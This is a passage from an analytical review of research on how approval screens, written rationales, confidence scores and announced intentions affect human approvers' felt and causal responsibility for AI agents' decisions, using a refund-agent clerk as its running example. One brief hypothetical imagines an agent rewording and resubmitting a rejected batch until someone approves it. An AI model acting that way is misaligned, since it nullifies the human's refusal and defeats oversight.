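The formula counts any part of the outcome that can't be predicted from the recommendation as the person's contribution, which leads to some odd scores. A clerk who ignores the agent and flips a coin has a causal share of 1, while one who reverses every recommendation has a share of 0 because the outcome can still be predicted perfectly from the recommendation.

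AI agents create a more practical problem because many of them send only requests to proceed. An agent handling refunds sends a request when it recommends paying and sends nothing when it doesn't. The clerk from the earlier example, who follows 95% of recommendations of each kind, has a share of 0.29 when "pay" and "refuse" recommendations are equally common. With the same habits, the clerk's share rises to 0.49 if 90% of the recommendations are to pay, and to 1 if all of them are, because a recommendation that never varies removes no uncertainty about the clerk's decision. A clerk who refuses one request in a thousand at random would also score 1, and for a clerk who refuses nothing the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

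The general version of the formula in Douer and Meyer avoids this in principle, because it conditions on everything the automated system has taken in and worked out, as well as on its final recommendation. Suppose the clerk refuses exactly those requests for which the agent reports a confidence score below 90%. The agent's own information then predicts every refusal, so the clerk's share is zero. If the clerk instead refuses after phoning the courier, the refusals rest on information the agent lacks and count towards the clerk's share.

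But the general version gives an awkward result for the eleven refunds that went to one fraudster. Suppose the agent had loaded the bank account numbers and failed to notice that they matched. An observer could predict from the agent's data what a clerk who reliably spots such matches would do, so the formula, taken literally, gives the clerk no causal share for catching a fraud that the agent missed. Douer and Meyer say that people can contribute by being better at selecting actions as well as by having independent information, but the formula captures independent information much better than skill at selecting actions.

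The measure is also an average over many decisions, and it assumes that the person and the system behave consistently over time. Douer and Meyer warn that it cannot be used to determine who was responsible for a single past event.

### A screen with two buttons

Whether an approver has a meaningful choice depends on what happens after "reject". A screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" isn't equivalent to having two options in the drone study, because participants with one option could also refuse it. Faas and colleagues describe these participants as either approving the recommendation or ignoring it and letting the drone crash. The participants refused 22 times in about 700 decisions.

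Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use "pseudo-option" for an option that only seems to let people influence the system, such as a stop button that doesn't work. They distinguish this from a real option that is merely unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. By this distinction, refusing the only action was a real but terrible option on the first nine drone flights, and every action on the tenth was a pseudo-option.

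How much control the clerk's "reject" button gives depends on what happens after a rejection. If the agent rewords the request and sends it again until someone approves, the button is a sham. If rejecting a batch makes 40 customers wait another week, the control is real, but using it is hard to justify without evidence. If rejecting sends the doubtful orders to a colleague who checks for fraud, the clerk has a meaningful choice. These buttons could look identical on the screen. The last drone flight suggests that people can feel responsible after choosing among useless actions, provided the actions look plausible, so a convincing sham might make the clerk feel as responsible as a real choice would. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to exploit this. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with only pseudo-options lacks the causal power that moral responsibility requires,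 whatever that person feels.

An approver may have real control that isn't worth using. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli dairy where sensors indicate that a milk tank is empty and an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors gives a false reading. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can instead walk to the tank, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty.

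The sensors are so reliable that even when the operator suspects a false alarm, the tank is empty 99.8% of the time. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, while checking costs about 748, so the best policy is always to flush. An operator who follows that policy has a causal share of zero. Yet when Douer and colleagues asked managers about a hypothetical case of ruined milk, the managers held the operator fully responsible.

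The managers' view has some logic. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure that scores a person's responsibility for a single event as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different for the person's action to decide the outcome. If a refund cannot go out without the clerk's approval, N is zero and the clerk scores 1 for every batch, because rejecting it would have kept the money in the shop. But if the clerk approves everything for a year, the clerk has had no effect on which of the agent's proposed refunds were paid. Approvers who feel fully responsible for one bad batch and barely involved in the work as a whole may therefore be right about both.

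Requiring a person to click doesn't by itself increase their share of responsibility either. Douer and Meyer note that, if timing is ignored, a system that waits for approval and one that proceeds unless someone stops it can have the same responsibility score. For the person's share to grow, their decisions have to differ from what the agent's information would predict, which on a two-button screen means refusing for independent reasons. An explanation can't give the person control if the "reject" button does nothing. If the button works, a line about a shared bank account gives the clerk a reason to press it, while a fluent case for paying may only help the clerk justify afterwards why they didn't.

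## Do written rationales make approvers feel more or less responsible?

A written rationale may change whether a clerk feels that a decision is theirs, even though the clerk can reject the recommendation either way. Few studies have tested this by giving two groups the same recommendations, showing the reasons to only one group, and asking both how responsible they feel. In the largest experiment, long rationales slightly reduced people's sense that a decision was their own. In two experiments that asked about blame after a mistake, people who saw rationales felt slightly more responsible. Most of these differences could be due to chance.

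### Long rationales and ownership of a decision

Margondai and colleagues wrote ten business scenarios, such as hiring someone, setting a budget or choosing a supplier, and gave an AI recommendation for each. They randomly assigned 278 students to see six to eight bullet points of reasoning with every recommendation, and 279 to see only a brief statement. After each scenario, the students rated the seven statements that make up the autonomy score. These covered responsibility, control and ownership of the decision, as well as whether their professional judgement would matter, whether they would feel independent, whether the decision reflected their values, and whether they had enough authority.

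The average rating was 3.73 out of 5 with the long rationale and 3.84 with the brief statement, a small difference (d = −0.19). If you picked one student at random from each group, the one who saw the long rationale would have the lower rating about 55% of the time.

Margondai and colleagues report only the average of the seven items, so the responsibility item could account for all of the drop or none of it. The scale's reliability of .92 implies that the items correlate at about 0.6 on average, so most likely all seven fell a little. But at that correlation, one item could easily have changed differently from the rest.

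The students answered a separate question about responsibility after the last scenario. Those who had seen long rationales averaged 3.45 and the others 3.54, but the difference was not significant (p = .36). Margondai and colleagues conclude that rationales make people feel less ownership in the moment without changing how they feel about working with AI in general.

That conclusion is premature. The gap of 0.09 points is nearly as large as the 0.11 on the main scale. It is not statistically significant because answers to the single question varied more and, judging by the degrees of freedom, only about 360 of the 557 students seem to have answered it. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.28 points to a rise of about 0.10, so the result is compatible with no effect on felt responsibility and also with an effect at least as large as the one on ownership.

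### Is the drop "robust"?

Margondai and colleagues call their finding robust. They don't report a p-value for the overall difference, but their means and standard deviations imply a p-value of about .02 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.20 points. The groups probably do differ, but the difference could be tiny.

The results for individual scenarios add less support than they seem to. The students rated ten scenarios, but the paper refers to "all six tested scenarios" and doesn't explain what happened to the other four. The long-rationale group scored lower in all six. Two of the differences were significant on their own, in scenarios about risk assessment (3.70 against 3.84, p = .016) and product development (3.72 against 3.85, p = .030). The agreement across scenarios is weaker evidence than it would be from six separate groups of people, because the same students rated them all. If the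 long-rationale group happened to include more diffident people, it would score lower every time.

The students also weren't really approvers. In the procedure the researchers describe, they read the situation, looked at the recommendation and rated the statements, but never accepted or refused anything. Their ratings are predictions of how they would feel, and people may be wrong about that.

Another limitation is that the comparison group got a brief statement with minimal explanation. That group had both fewer reasons and less to read, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Eight bullet points of filler with no reasons in them might have lowered the scores just as much.

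Margondai and colleagues attribute the drop to the processes behind their "paradox hypothesis", but they did not measure any of those processes. The data do not support the idea that long rationales make a decision seem too complex, since the drop was about the same for routine decisions (0.11 points) as for complex ones (0.09). The researchers interpret this consistency as a sign of a fundamental psychological response, but it would also fit a simple response to the amount of text.

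### Personality differences are only a lead

Margondai and colleagues also divided the students by personality, and they call the result for openness to experience their most important theoretical finding. With long rationales, students low in openness scored 0.17 points lower and those high in openness 0.06 points higher. Extraverts scored 0.20 points lower and introverts 0.03 lower. The researchers conclude that curious people benefit from detailed explanations while conventional thinkers find them constraining, and they recommend adapting explanations to the user's personality.

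The evidence for these personality differences is too weak to rely on. The researchers report no significance tests for them, but p-values estimated from their group averages are about .03 for the contrast between high and low openness and about .08 for the contrast between extraverts and introverts. The researchers made eleven such comparisons, covering five personality traits, gender, age, year of study, AI use, attitude to AI and type of decision. With that many, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would look as strong as the openness result by chance. The benefit to students high in openness is especially uncertain, because a gain of 0.06 points in a group of 182 is indistinguishable from zero.

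The claims about gender and age have similar problems. Men's scores fell by 0.14 points and women's by 0.06, but chance could easily produce a gap that size between two subgroups. Scores did not fall among students aged 23 to 25, which the researchers attribute to greater experience. Yet they fell by 0.14 points among the 35 students aged 26 or over, slightly more than among the youngest. There may still be real differences between people, but a shop would have little evidence for using a personality test to choose its clerks' approval screens.

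### When an explanation shifts responsibility to the AI

Approvers might also feel less responsible because an explanation makes the AI seem more responsible. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in an online experiment with 200 people. Each participant judged whether twelve cars cost more or less than $15,000. They gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with a factor-based explanation, which showed how the car's features had influenced the estimate. The other 98 saw only the answer.

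The AI was originally 98% accurate. The researchers tampered with some of its input data so that it was wrong half the time, and never told participants whether their answers were right. On average, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about 1.0 times in twelve, and corrected a mistake by following the AI about 0.6 times. Over half never made the harmful switch.

After the task, participants rated how transparent, competent and responsible for the outcome the AI was. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a path model, which uses linked regressions to estimate how much of the association between two variables runs through other variables. The coefficients appear to be standardised, so a value of 0.5 would mean that a one-standard-deviation rise in one variable goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the next.

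The explanation raised perceived transparency (0.192). People who found the AI more transparent assigned it more responsibility (0.664), and people who assigned it more responsibility followed more wrong advice (0.327). A parallel path runs through trust in the AI's competence. The model also includes a direct link, in which greater perceived transparency goes with following *less* wrong advice.

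| Path from perceived transparency to following wrong advice | Calculation | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | 0.217 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | 0.211 |
| Total | −0.255 + 0.217 + 0.211 | 0.173 |

The two indirect paths add up to 0.428, which outweighs the direct benefit of −0.255 and leaves a total effect of 0.173, a net harm. Matschak and colleagues interpret this as a double-edged effect, in which transparency helps people spot bad advice but also leads them to trust the AI and leave responsibility to it.

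This could be true, and it would fit the prediction that a rationale makes an AI look like the one who decided. But the model is much weaker evidence about explanations than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanation. Everything after that is a correlation between things participants did or reported. The total of 0.173 is for *perceived* transparency, which the explanation changed only modestly, so the figure for the explanation itself is about 0.03 (0.192 × 0.173). That is one additional harmful switch for every eleven or so people who each judge twelve cars.

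The behaviour may also have come before the beliefs, since participants answered the survey after all twelve tasks. Someone who had switched to the AI's answer three times would have good reason to agree that the outcome was "largely due to the AI's estimation", one of the four items in the responsibility scale. In that case, following advice caused the rating, and the 0.327 reflects people accurately describing what they had just done.

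Another vignette experiment, *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, shows how easily this kind of model can mislead. Its 300 participants judged how responsible a fictional legal reviewer was when an AI played a smaller or larger part. Ratings of the reviewer's ownership and control were statistically linked to responsibility, but the researchers warn against treating these as separate causes because the vignettes directly described the reviewer's authority and ability to override the AI. Matschak's items have a similar overlap between the supposed cause and the behaviour it is meant to explain.

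The direct benefit of transparency is also uncertain. People who saw the AI as more transparent followed slightly *more* wrong advice (a correlation of 0.14). The relationship becomes negative only when comparing people who trust the AI equally and hold it equally responsible. Because the three ratings correlate at between 0.63 and 0.77, relatively few people differ much on one while matching on the others. The estimate of −0.255 depends heavily on those few people and is barely significant (p = .045).

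In the simpler comparison that preserves random assignment, the correlation between receiving an explanation and assigning responsibility to the AI is 0.10. That is about a third of a point on the seven-point scale, and it is not significant in a sample of 200 (p is about .16). The correlation between receiving an explanation and following wrong advice is almost identical, at 0.105. Both correlations are in the direction Matschak and colleagues predicted, but the true effects could easily be zero.

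Even a solid result here would not show whether approvers feel more or less responsible, because participants rated only the AI and not themselves. When a scale rates one party at a time, people can assign more responsibility to the AI without assigning less to themselves. A clerk could agree that the AI deserves credit for most of the work and still feel answerable for the eleven fraudulent refunds.

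### Explanations and self-blame after a mistake

Some older experiments did ask people about themselves. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), 410 people used an AI app to help them decide which mushrooms in 15 photographs were safe to pick. About half saw only the app's verdict. The others also saw similar example images and a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the verdict. Everyone then imagined that they had trusted the app and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous.

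People who had used the app with explanations blamed themselves slightly more (5.53 against 5.34 out of 7, p = .15) and the AI less (3.72 against 4.15, p = .012). In line with the knowledge condition, Leichtmann and colleagues had suggested that explanations might make it harder to use an AI as a scapegoat, because people who can see signs of a bad classification can't easily claim they had no way of knowing.

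Their second experiment, with 501 people, tested three kinds of explanation separately and did not confirm the fall in blame for the AI. Self-blame was 4.61 without explanations, 4.71 with heat maps, 4.95 with similar images, and 4.74 with image regions labelled by what the AI had detected. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

However, all four self-blame differences are positive. A rough pooling of the two experiments gives an increase of about 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.28. In the second experiment, people also blamed themselves more if they thought they could have recognised the mistake. This correlation fits the idea that explanations increase felt responsibility when they give people a chance to catch an error, but guilt could just as well make people think they should have noticed.

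These experiments differ from an approval screen in important ways. The explanations were mostly pictures, such as a heat map over a mushroom, which don't give written reasons why it is safe to eat. In the first experiment, the story about the poisoned friend also didn't mention an explanation, so participants had to imagine what the app would have shown them. Someone who had read a clear but wrong argument that the mushroom was safe might feel more deceived than negligent.

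### Comparing the experiments

*Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025), studies threat to professional identity, a feeling related to responsibility. They described an AI that predicts sepsis to 292 medical students and physicians, and varied whether it explained its advice. Respondents trusted the AI more when it explained its advice, but they also felt that their professional identity was under more threat. Requiring doctors to sign for decisions based on the AI increased the threat by about as much as the explanation did (β = 0.339 and 0.351, respectively).

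The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that doctors who can see what an AI can do may expect to lose authority and status to it. Margondai and colleagues similarly suggest that long rationales make the AI look like the expert. But feeling threatened is different from feeling less responsible. A doctor who must sign for an AI's decision may feel threatened because they are still responsible for it.

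The table compares these experiments. Where the researchers did not report a standardised difference or its 95% interval, the figures were calculated from their averages, test statistics or correlations. A positive number means the score was higher with the explanation, or with the longer one. The table leaves out experiments on confidence scores and on explanations of automated driving because they raise separate issues. Other relevant experiments may well exist.

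| Experiment | People | Explanation | Measure | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margondai and colleagues, main scale | 557 | Six to eight reasons, compared with a brief statement | Ownership and control, with one item of seven on responsibility | −0.19 (−0.36 to −0.02) |
| Margondai and colleagues, separate question | About 360 | Same | Responsibility when working with AI | −0.10 (−0.30 to 0.11) |
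| Leichtmann and colleagues, first experiment | 410 | Heat map and similar images | Self-blame after an imagined poisoning | 0.14 (−0.05 to 0.34) |
| Leichtmann and colleagues, second experiment | 501 | Heat map | Same | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.31) |
| | | Similar images | Same | 0.25 (0.01 to 0.50) |
| | | Labelled image regions | Same | 0.10 (−0.15 to 0.34) |
| Matschak and colleagues | 200 | Factors behind a price estimate | Responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.48) |
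| Ackerhans and colleagues | 292 | Explained sepsis prediction | Threat to professional identity | β = 0.35 (p = .02) |

Leichtmann and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation, and the interval for similar images is not corrected for this. With their correction, the p-value is .15.

Most of these experiments were too small to reliably detect the effects they were looking for. An experiment needs about 870 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. Matschak and colleagues assumed a medium-sized effect and calculated that 153 people would be enough. The non-significant results are therefore weak evidence that explanations make no difference, though they do make a large effect on these measures unlikely.

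Other features of a decision seem to matter far more than the length of the rationale. Length accounted for less than 1% of the variation in autonomy scores among Margondai's students. In the drone study, the number of available options accounted for 36% of the variation in felt responsibility, or somewhat less if the printed statistic is wrong. If the shop wants the clerk to feel responsible, it should probably consider what "reject" does before how many reasons to print above it.

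The opposite results for ownership and self-blame don't necessarily conflict. Margondai and colleagues asked about decisions with no known outcome, while Leichtmann and colleagues asked about a friend who had been poisoned. A long rationale could make the clerk feel less involved when approving a batch but more at fault once the fraud comes to light, because the signs were on the screen. The kind of explanation could also account for the difference. Bullet points give reasons to accept the AI's recommendation, while a heat map gives people something to check. Because the experiments differ in both respects, we can't tell which difference explains the results.

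These experiments also can't show whether an explanation's effect comes from its content or merely from its presence, because none of them included a third group that received a long, confident but uninformative rationale.

### Rationales change decisions more than feelings

Reasons have had much larger effects on what people decide. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), participants faced moral dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, a supposed AI, actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice, gave answers that went against the usual view. For one group, the recordings added a sentence or two of reasoning, such as an appeal to minimising harm. These participants conformed much more than those who heard the answers alone (d = 0.80), and nearly as much as people who faced a unanimous group of six humans.

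That is about four times the drop in ownership that Margondai and colleagues found with a much shorter rationale. The comparison is loose because the tasks have little in common and the participants heard the reasons instead of reading them. Venerina and colleagues measured mood and mental effort but not felt responsibility, so their experiment doesn't show whether the participants who gave way also felt less responsible for the choice.

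Explanations can also make people rely more on bad advice. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an AI's assessments. For three of the applicants, the AI's suitability score was 40% too low. Participants who saw explanations stayed closer to these wrong scores than participants who didn't. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference.

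The form of the rationale also matters. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had people report illegal social media posts under the correct provision of German law. One group saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and another saw arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI was wrong, 46% of the first group chose the correct provision, compared with 74% of the second, even though the arguments the second group saw still favoured the wrong one. When the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well (87% and 82%). No group saw the single suggestion without its rationale, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rationale from that of the suggestion.

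If a rationale makes approvers agree with the AI more often, it usually reduces their causal responsibility. These experiments suggest that approvers could change their behaviour in this way with little or no change in how responsible they feel. This is a guess, because none of the experiments measured both in the same people. If it's right, the clerk could go from refusing one recommendation in five to refusing one in twenty and still report feeling about as responsible as before.

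## Do confidence scores and announced intentions restore a sense of control?

An agent that gives the clerk no reasons for its 40 refunds could still show what it is about to do, or how sure it is. Researchers have tested both as remedies for the loss of control people report when a machine takes over part of their task. Most of this work comes from the group behind the flight simulator study, in which Berberian and colleagues found that people felt less agency with every step the autopilot took over. The group attributes much of this loss to opacity. People who can't tell what a machine is going to do have trouble connecting its actions with anything they wanted or expected, so those actions don't feel like their own.

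### Announcing the next step

Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, ran two experiments to test how messages about what an aircraft system would do next affected the people supervising it. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, describe one such message. The word "AVOID" appeared with an arrow, and a mark on a circle showed which direction the system had picked. The message contained no reasons for the choice. The abstract by Le Goff and colleagues lists acceptance and performance as the demonstrated benefits of the messages. Pagliari and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2018 paper, say the messages strengthened the sense of control as well.

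The review explains these benefits with a sequence that runs from intention to action to effect. People acting alone know what they intend and can check whether the effect matches it, while people supervising a system see only its action and the effect. An announcement lets them know the system's intention as well. If the system then does what it announced, the result fits a prediction, much as it does after one's own action.

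Pagliari and colleagues also borrow a model that separates three levels of intention. A distal intention is a long-term goal, a proximal intention is a plan fitted to the present situation, and a motor intention is a detailed movement. For the refund agent, the distal intention might be to settle every complaint about lost parcels by Friday, and the proximal one to pay these 40 customers at 17:00. Pagliari and colleagues argue that systems should display both, because people who act together feel more agency when they share their intentions. A clerk who sees both can also notice when the next step doesn't serve the goal, for example because a customer on the list never reported a lost parcel.

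A result can match a prediction without the person having controlled anything, and this is the argument's weak point. Pagliari and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which people felt more agency over a movement made by someone hidden from view when they had first heard instructions for it. A machine's announcement could have the same effect. The review accepts that the feeling of control may be illusory, and argues that this ethical problem must be weighed against the benefit of keeping operators engaged. Accepting the illusion may be defensible for a pilot who might have to take over in an emergency. It's harder to defend for a clerk whose only job is to decide whether to send the money, because a clerk who wrongly feels in control has less reason to check.

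### Cooking with an AI that shows its plans

Members of the group later tested announcements in *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) had 60 people play 50 short games with an AI cook. Half of them could see the AI's intentions at all three levels. These players trusted the AI more, but their scores were no better and they pressed fewer keys themselves (p = .046). The announcements also raised the AI's perceived contribution to the team by more than its actual contribution.

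*Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation* (Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari) summarises that experiment and two more. In the second, 68 people could also hand ingredients to the AI. Players who saw its intentions did so more often, and their teams scored significantly worse. The AI cooked poorly, and in the first experiment players had done better by acting for themselves than by coordinating with it. Knowing the AI's plans made people more willing to help with them, whether or not the plans were good. In an approver, that willingness looks like a step towards overreliance.

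The third experiment is the most relevant because it measured felt responsibility directly. After each game, the 100 players rated how responsible they felt for its success and how much control they had felt, both on a five-point scale. In half the games, both cooks could reach everything. In the other half, only the human could reach some of the ingredients, so the team could not succeed without them. Players who saw the AI's intentions felt more responsible in the games where they had to contribute. The paper shows this in a chart without test statistics, so the size and reliability of the effect are hard to judge.

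The clerk resembles these players in that the agent can't pay anyone without the clerk's approval. But the players fetched onions, while the clerk only gives permission. The players were also rating their share in a success, and people like taking credit. A rise in the credit they took for a finished soup is weak evidence of whether they would feel answerable for €880 paid to a fraudster.

The control ratings may be more useful. Announcements raised people's sense of control in the more successful games and lowered it when the cooperation went badly. The announcements may therefore have made that sense more accurate without making it stronger overall, which is probably what a designer of approval screens should want.

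A doctoral thesis on the same game, *Explicabilité de l'agent artificiel* (2023), found that the gain in trust disappeared when the AI showed only its proximal or only its motor intentions. This fits the review's proposal that people need both levels of intention, although the result concerns trust rather than control. The thesis also found that announcements made less difference when the AI was a better cook. If that holds elsewhere, announcements will make the least difference with the competent agents that businesses are most likely to deploy.

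### When the machine overrides the person's wishes

The preprint *Aligning Minds and Machines* (2026) tested proximal and distal explanations in a simulated self-driving car. A proximal explanation might be that the car is moving left to pass a van, and a distal one that this is the quickest way to the hospital. Participants either controlled the car themselves or had help from an AI, and saw one kind of explanation, both kinds or none. They rated how much control they felt, and the researchers also recorded temporal binding.

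AI assistance significantly reduced the control that people reported. Explanations partly restored it, and combining proximal and distal reasons worked best. "Partly" could mean anything from a tenth of the loss to nine tenths, and the practical value of explanations depends on how much they restored. Still, this is a better test of restoration than most, because the study first found a loss and then examined how far explanations reversed it.

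The explanations had less effect when people had said what they wanted and got something else. Someone who asks to turn left and finds the car turning right may understand why, but they still didn't get to decide. An approval screen normally avoids this problem because the clerk can refuse before anything happens. The problem returns if the agent can resubmit a rejected batch, and the driving result suggests that a better explanation won't fully make up for ignoring the clerk's decision.

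### A system that states its confidence

*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022) tested confidence scores in a task where people avoided an obstacle. They chose the direction on some trials, and the system imposed it on others. The system sometimes displayed its confidence in the direction to take. The researchers used ratings and temporal binding, and report that people had a stronger sense of agency, performed better and viewed the system more favourably when it displayed its confidence. The follow-up study used an effect size of d = 0.4 from this study to plan its sample size.

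The 2022 abstract describes the aim as "partially restoring" agency, but its results don't fit that description well. People also had a stronger sense of agency when the system made the decision for them, so it isn't clear that automation in this task had taken away any agency that a confidence score could restore.

The follow-up, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), varied how reliable the system was. On each trial, a cloud of dots drifted left or right among other dots moving at random, and participants pressed an arrow key to avoid it. A sound followed within a second and a half, and they estimated the delay before learning whether the choice had been right. Participants chose the arrow on half of the trials, and on the other half the system chose it and they had to press it.

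The system came in three versions, one worse than the participants, one about as good, and one better. On half of the trials it showed its confidence in each of the two directions. The researchers calibrated these scores to the version's reliability and the difficulty of the trial, so a low score meant a higher risk of error. Approvers usually have no guarantee that the scores they see are calibrated this way.

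Each participant completed 432 trials over two days. The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed data from 34, after excluding six whose estimates bore almost no relation to the real delays. They deliberately left out ratings of agency, so the study's only measure of agency is temporal binding, where a more negative number means stronger binding.

The table gives the average scores in milliseconds. The paper prints only four of the ten. The six marked ≈ are calculated from its overall averages, which is possible because every condition had the same number of trials.

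| Trials | No confidence score | Confidence score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant chooses | −121 | ≈ −153 |
| System chooses | −156 | ≈ −147 |
| Least reliable system | ≈ −134 | −184 |
| Middle system | ≈ −147 | ≈ −146 |
| Most reliable system | ≈ −134 | −121 |

The paper prints the last figure as 120.95, but it must be missing a minus sign. The most reliable system averaged −127 across both kinds of trial, so if the figure with confidence scores were +121, the figure without them would have to be an implausible −376.

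When the system showed its confidence, binding was 63 ms stronger with the least reliable version than with the most reliable one. Without confidence scores, reliability made no difference. The direct test of whether the scores changed the effect of reliability gave p = .034, but this is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test, because the researchers tested fifteen effects on binding. If none of those effects were real, at least one would still have p < .05 about half the time.

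According to the abstract, sense of agency increased with the most explicable system. Across all trials, the increase is about 12 ms (−150 against −138), and the results section reports no significant overall effect of showing confidence. By the averages in the table, a confidence score strengthened binding by about 49 ms with the worst system, made no difference with the middle one and weakened it by 13 ms with the best. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a shop using the best agent on the market would strengthen its approvers' sense of agency by showing them confidence scores.

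The result for who made the choice has much stronger statistical support (p < .001). Without confidence scores, binding was 35 ms stronger when people pressed the arrow the system had picked than when they chose for themselves. Most researchers would expect the opposite, which is what Berberian and colleagues found in the flight simulator. With confidence scores, the difference was no longer significant.

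It disappeared because binding became stronger in the trials where people chose. When the system chose, confidence scores left binding about the same or slightly weaker. In the trials where people chose, the scores also served as a recommendation, because a participant who saw 80 for left and 20 for right could tell which option the AI favored. Participants without scores got no recommendation, so those trials compare having an AI's advice with having none. Judging the effect of scores on an approval screen would require comparing them with a bare recommendation that people could refuse, and the experiment has no such condition.

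### Do people work harder with a poor system?

Vantrepotte and colleagues think that people use confidence scores to decide how much effort to put into a task. An unreliable system needs watching, so people work harder, and the extra effort strengthens their sense of agency. With a reliable system they can relax. If they can't see the scores, they don't know when to work harder and when to relax, so the system's reliability stops affecting their sense of agency. In the refund example, a score of 61% would lead the clerk to check the orders again, and doing so would make the decision feel more like the clerk's own.

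Several of the other results count against the idea that effort strengthens binding, although it does account for the figures on reliability. The researchers didn't measure effort, but the hard trials obviously demanded more of it than the easy ones, since people choosing for themselves got 67% of the hard trials right and 94% of the easy ones. If effort strengthened binding, the hard trials should have produced more binding, but they didn't. With the least reliable system, binding was −161 ms on easy trials and −157 ms on hard ones. Pressing an arrow that the system has already picked also presumably takes less effort than working out the answer, yet without confidence scores it produced the stronger binding.

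In the 2022 experiment, people reported more effort and a stronger sense of agency when the task was harder, as the theory predicts. But when the system showed its confidence, they reported less effort and more agency, so the confidence scores can't have raised agency simply by making people try harder.

Alternatively, a poor system's scores may have given participants a more meaningful choice because the numbers for the two directions were nearly even. Le and colleagues proposed something similar to explain why binding grew stronger when a partner could also act. If this explanation is right, the effect of reliability should appear mainly in trials where people had a choice. The 2023 paper reports no significant difference of that kind, so this explanation, like the previous one, doesn't fit all of the data.

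Confidence scores did help people make better decisions. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with them and 79% without, though the gain was significant only with the most reliable system, whose advice was worth taking. On hard trials, the scores also made it easier to tell the three versions of the system apart, and people's agreement with the imposed choices followed the system's reliability more closely. These are good reasons to show a well-calibrated score, whether or not it makes anyone feel more in control.

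The usefulness ratings fit less well with the group's wider theory. Pagliari and colleagues propose that explanations strengthen the sense of agency, which makes systems more acceptable. In the 2023 study, the average usefulness rating rose from 45 for the least reliable version to 67 for the most reliable, while binding grew weaker. People therefore rated highest the version that, by this measure, gave them the least sense of agency. Vantrepotte and colleagues respond that binding may reflect the effort people think they should invest, and that acceptability is closer to the control they feel. If so, the binding scores were not a good measure of felt control, and the experiment loses most of its value as evidence that confidence scores increase the sense of agency.

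### From feeling in control to feeling answerable

Researchers in this area often draw conclusions about responsibility from evidence about agency. Pagliari and colleagues cite evidence that people have less sense of agency when they follow or give orders, and conclude that ordering someone to act "inevitably reduces the sense of responsibility". Journalists do this too. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* reported that people working with the avatar Bobby "consciously felt less responsible for the outcome", although they had rated their control, not their responsibility.

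People may need some sense of agency to feel responsible at all, but a stronger sense of agency doesn't necessarily make them feel more responsible.

The dot experiment shows that inferring responsibility from binding can go badly wrong. Vantrepotte and colleagues write that the sense of agency expresses causal responsibility for the outcome of a decision. Without confidence scores, binding was stronger when people had to press the system's arrow than when they chose freely. The people who had to press the system's arrow had no alternative, and their causal share of the decision was zero by the measure that Douer and Meyer use. If stronger binding meant more responsibility, they would be more responsible than the people who chose freely, a conclusion that the control condition for responsibility rules out.

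These tasks also lacked the stakes that would make responsibility a moral matter. The worst outcome was a red cross on the screen or an undelivered soup. Nobody lost money or had to explain themselves to a customer. People's sense of responsibility for such outcomes may well work differently from their sense of responsibility for harm. Apart from the kitchen experiment, which had participants rate their responsibility for success, these studies didn't measure how responsible people felt.

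By contrast, Suryana (2026) claims in a proposition published alongside a doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible during automated driving is to make sure they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. "Only" is surely too strong, but if perceived danger matters even roughly this much, the content of an announcement or a score could matter more than its presence. A clerk would read a score of 98% as reassurance and 61% as a warning. Averaging results across high and low scores could therefore hide opposite effects on how responsible clerks feel.

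A confidence score can also affect whether clerks are responsible, regardless of how responsible they feel. Responsibility depends partly on what a person knew (the knowledge condition), and a clerk who approves a batch marked 61% can't claim to have had no idea of the risk.

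## Do approvers read explanations, or avoid them?

A 61% confidence score or a rationale can warn the clerk only if the clerk reads it. An unread explanation can change how responsible the clerk feels only by being there, for example by making the agent look thorough. Some approvers skip explanations because they have no time or expect to learn nothing, while others would rather not know what the explanations say. The reason matters morally, because a clerk who had no time to read has a better excuse than one who preferred not to know.

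### Explanations under time pressure

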